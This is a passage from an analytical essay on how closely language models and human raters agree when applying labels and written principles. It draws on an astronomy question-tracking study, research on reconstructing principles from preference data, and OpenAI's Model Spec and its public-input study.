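*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, August 2026) also found that models agreed with one another far more than people did, but drew the opposite conclusion. Raters used the abstracts of later papers to decide what had become of 90 research questions in astronomy. The labels were again categories, recording whether scientists had answered a question, partly addressed it, raised it themselves without answering it, or ignored it.

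Two frontier models from different companies agreed with a kappa of 0.60, while the kappa between Mao, who isn't an expert in astronomy, and a professional annotation team was only 0.17. Berlin and Swanda mostly blame people for the human disagreement in their study, but Mao blames the labels, because "substantially" answering a question can mean different things to careful readers.

The models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people. All five models in the study had a kappa between 0.17 and 0.26 with the professional team. Checking the models only against each other would therefore have overstated their reliability by a factor of about three.

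The kappas suggest that the models shared a way of reading the labels that the people didn't, although it is possible that the models were right and the people careless. If all four raters were making independent mistakes about one true label, the models' kappa with each other times the people's kappa with each other should roughly equal the product of the two kappas from pairing each model with a different person. The first product is about 0.10 (0.60 × 0.17), and the second is about 0.004 (0.02 × 0.21). With 90 items and two people, this is only a rough check.

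The names of the labels may partly explain why models agree with each other. Mao had one model, GPT-4.1, label the questions again with the same definitions but with codes such as "L1" in place of the names. Its kappa with its own earlier labels was 0.57, compared with more than 0.9 when it reran the original version. The model was evidently relying on the associations of words like "answered" as well as on the definitions, and models trained on similar text probably share many of those associations.

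Models can also agree because they avoid the same label. The highest kappa in the study, 0.71, was between GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o chose "answered" for only two of the 90 questions and GPT-4-turbo for four, while GPT-4.1 chose it for 25.

Berlin and Swanda compare models from different companies because models from the same company tend to share biases. That helps, but the two models with a kappa of 0.60 also came from different companies, as did the two in the vaccination study whose suggested labels were more like each other's than like people's. A developer could test whether models are following a definition by reversing one of its rulings. If the new text permits piracy and the models keep flagging it, their agreement comes from their training rather than the definition.

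### The same principle, read by different models

Written principles can run into the same problem when models apply them to preference pairs. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used pairs from PRISM and two other human preference datasets. They had language models write principles that might explain people's choices, then had six models apply the same principles to the same pairs. Each model decided whether a principle applied and, if so, which response the principle favoured.

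When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they picked the same response 72% to 73% of the time. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about as often. A single model that applied the same principle twice picked the same response about 81% of the time. So about 19 of the 27 or 28 points of disagreement between models would have appeared even with a single model. The remaining eight or so come from differences in how models interpret the principle. Running one model several times could reduce the 19 points but not the eight, as in Kishore's simulated data.

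Even when models agree on what each principle means, they may combine the principles differently. A list of principles doesn't settle, for example, whether one that favours the more accurate response should outweigh one that favours the shorter response. Clifford and colleagues compared showing a model the whole list and letting it choose with counting how many principles favoured each response. The two methods picked the same winner 73% of the time, and 78% after the researchers had filtered out weak principles and rewritten vague ones.

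A reward model trained on such labels learns whatever trade-offs the labelling model happened to make, none of which are in the list of principles. Clifford and colleagues suggest looking for pairs whose label changes with the labelling model or the method of combining principles, and having people revise the principles before training.

Cisco's definitions have an ordered test and rulings on hard cases, which may be why models agree more closely when applying them. But the tasks are also very different. Most ordinary conversations plainly aren't harassment, while a rater comparing two responses has to choose one even when both are good. Berlin and Swanda tested only content moderation. Anyone writing an equally thorough definition of "the better response" would have to decide how much length is worth in an answer about necklaces.

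### Asking the public about OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI makes many such rulings in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company released the first draft in May 2024, and a news article that month, *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, described it as guidelines for the human raters whose judgments are used in training.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company writes so much down. It says that specific guidance reduces variation in responses to similar prompts, and that a value such as honesty doesn't settle what to do when it conflicts with another, such as warmth. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models still need rules, because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make and people can't debate an unwritten boundary. The company also compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law, since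 no text can anticipate every case.

About seven months earlier, OpenAI had published *Collective alignment* (2025), a test of how well the document matched public opinion. The company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. It chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and prepared four responses to each, three written to represent different opinions and one from GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the responses to between five and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

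GPT-5 Thinking, a language model, ranked responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Human raters assessed the same responses without having to read the Spec, and they agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

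The 80% could arise in different ways. Suppose it is measured over pairs of responses, and 80% of people prefer the same response in every pair. If the Spec always favours the majority's choice, agreement with it will be 80%, which is the most any single document could achieve, although two participants would agree with each other only 68% of the time. The figure would also be 80% if people all agreed with one another and rejected the Spec's choice on one pair in five, but then OpenAI could match everyone by changing the text.

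It is also unclear how much of the agreement is due to the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. A useful control would have the same model rank the responses without the Spec. If people still agreed with it nearly 80% of the time, the agreement would mostly reflect what the model had already learned about human preferences.

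The company turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept whatever increased agreement between the ranking model and the participants. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether their explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. Another weakness of the automated method is that it rewards wording that one particular model happens to interpret in the desired way.

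OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Some only clarified ambiguous wording, while others would have changed a principle. During the internal review, staff also considered risks that participants judging single responses had no reason to think about, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about what people want, and OpenAI kept the authority to decide.

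### Fewer written rules

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values for its models: staying faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of its detailed guidance on style and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. The company kept firmer defaults on matters such as objectivity.

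Instructions for human raters may not change in the same way, since the Spec isn't a full account of how OpenAI trains its models. If they do, raters will probably agree less about style, because they will judge it by their own tastes. That wouldn't matter if the target really is what users prefer. Disagreement over whether a response is objective would still need fixing, because OpenAI has kept its own standard for objectivity.

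Models might still agree about style with almost no written rules, because they learned similar habits in training. This agreement would be harder to interpret than agreement under a long definition. When models that follow Cisco's text all flag a request for pirated films, a reader with access to the text can find the line responsible and dispute it. If the models all prefer a bulleted list and no rule mentions lists, the developer would have to ask users whether they like lists.

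Examples could supply some of the missing detail, but Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026) complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. Raters who practised on them would agree almost perfectly but could still disagree on harder pairs. Pairs on which raters have already disagreed after reading the Spec would make better examples, provided OpenAI is willing to decide which response in each is better.
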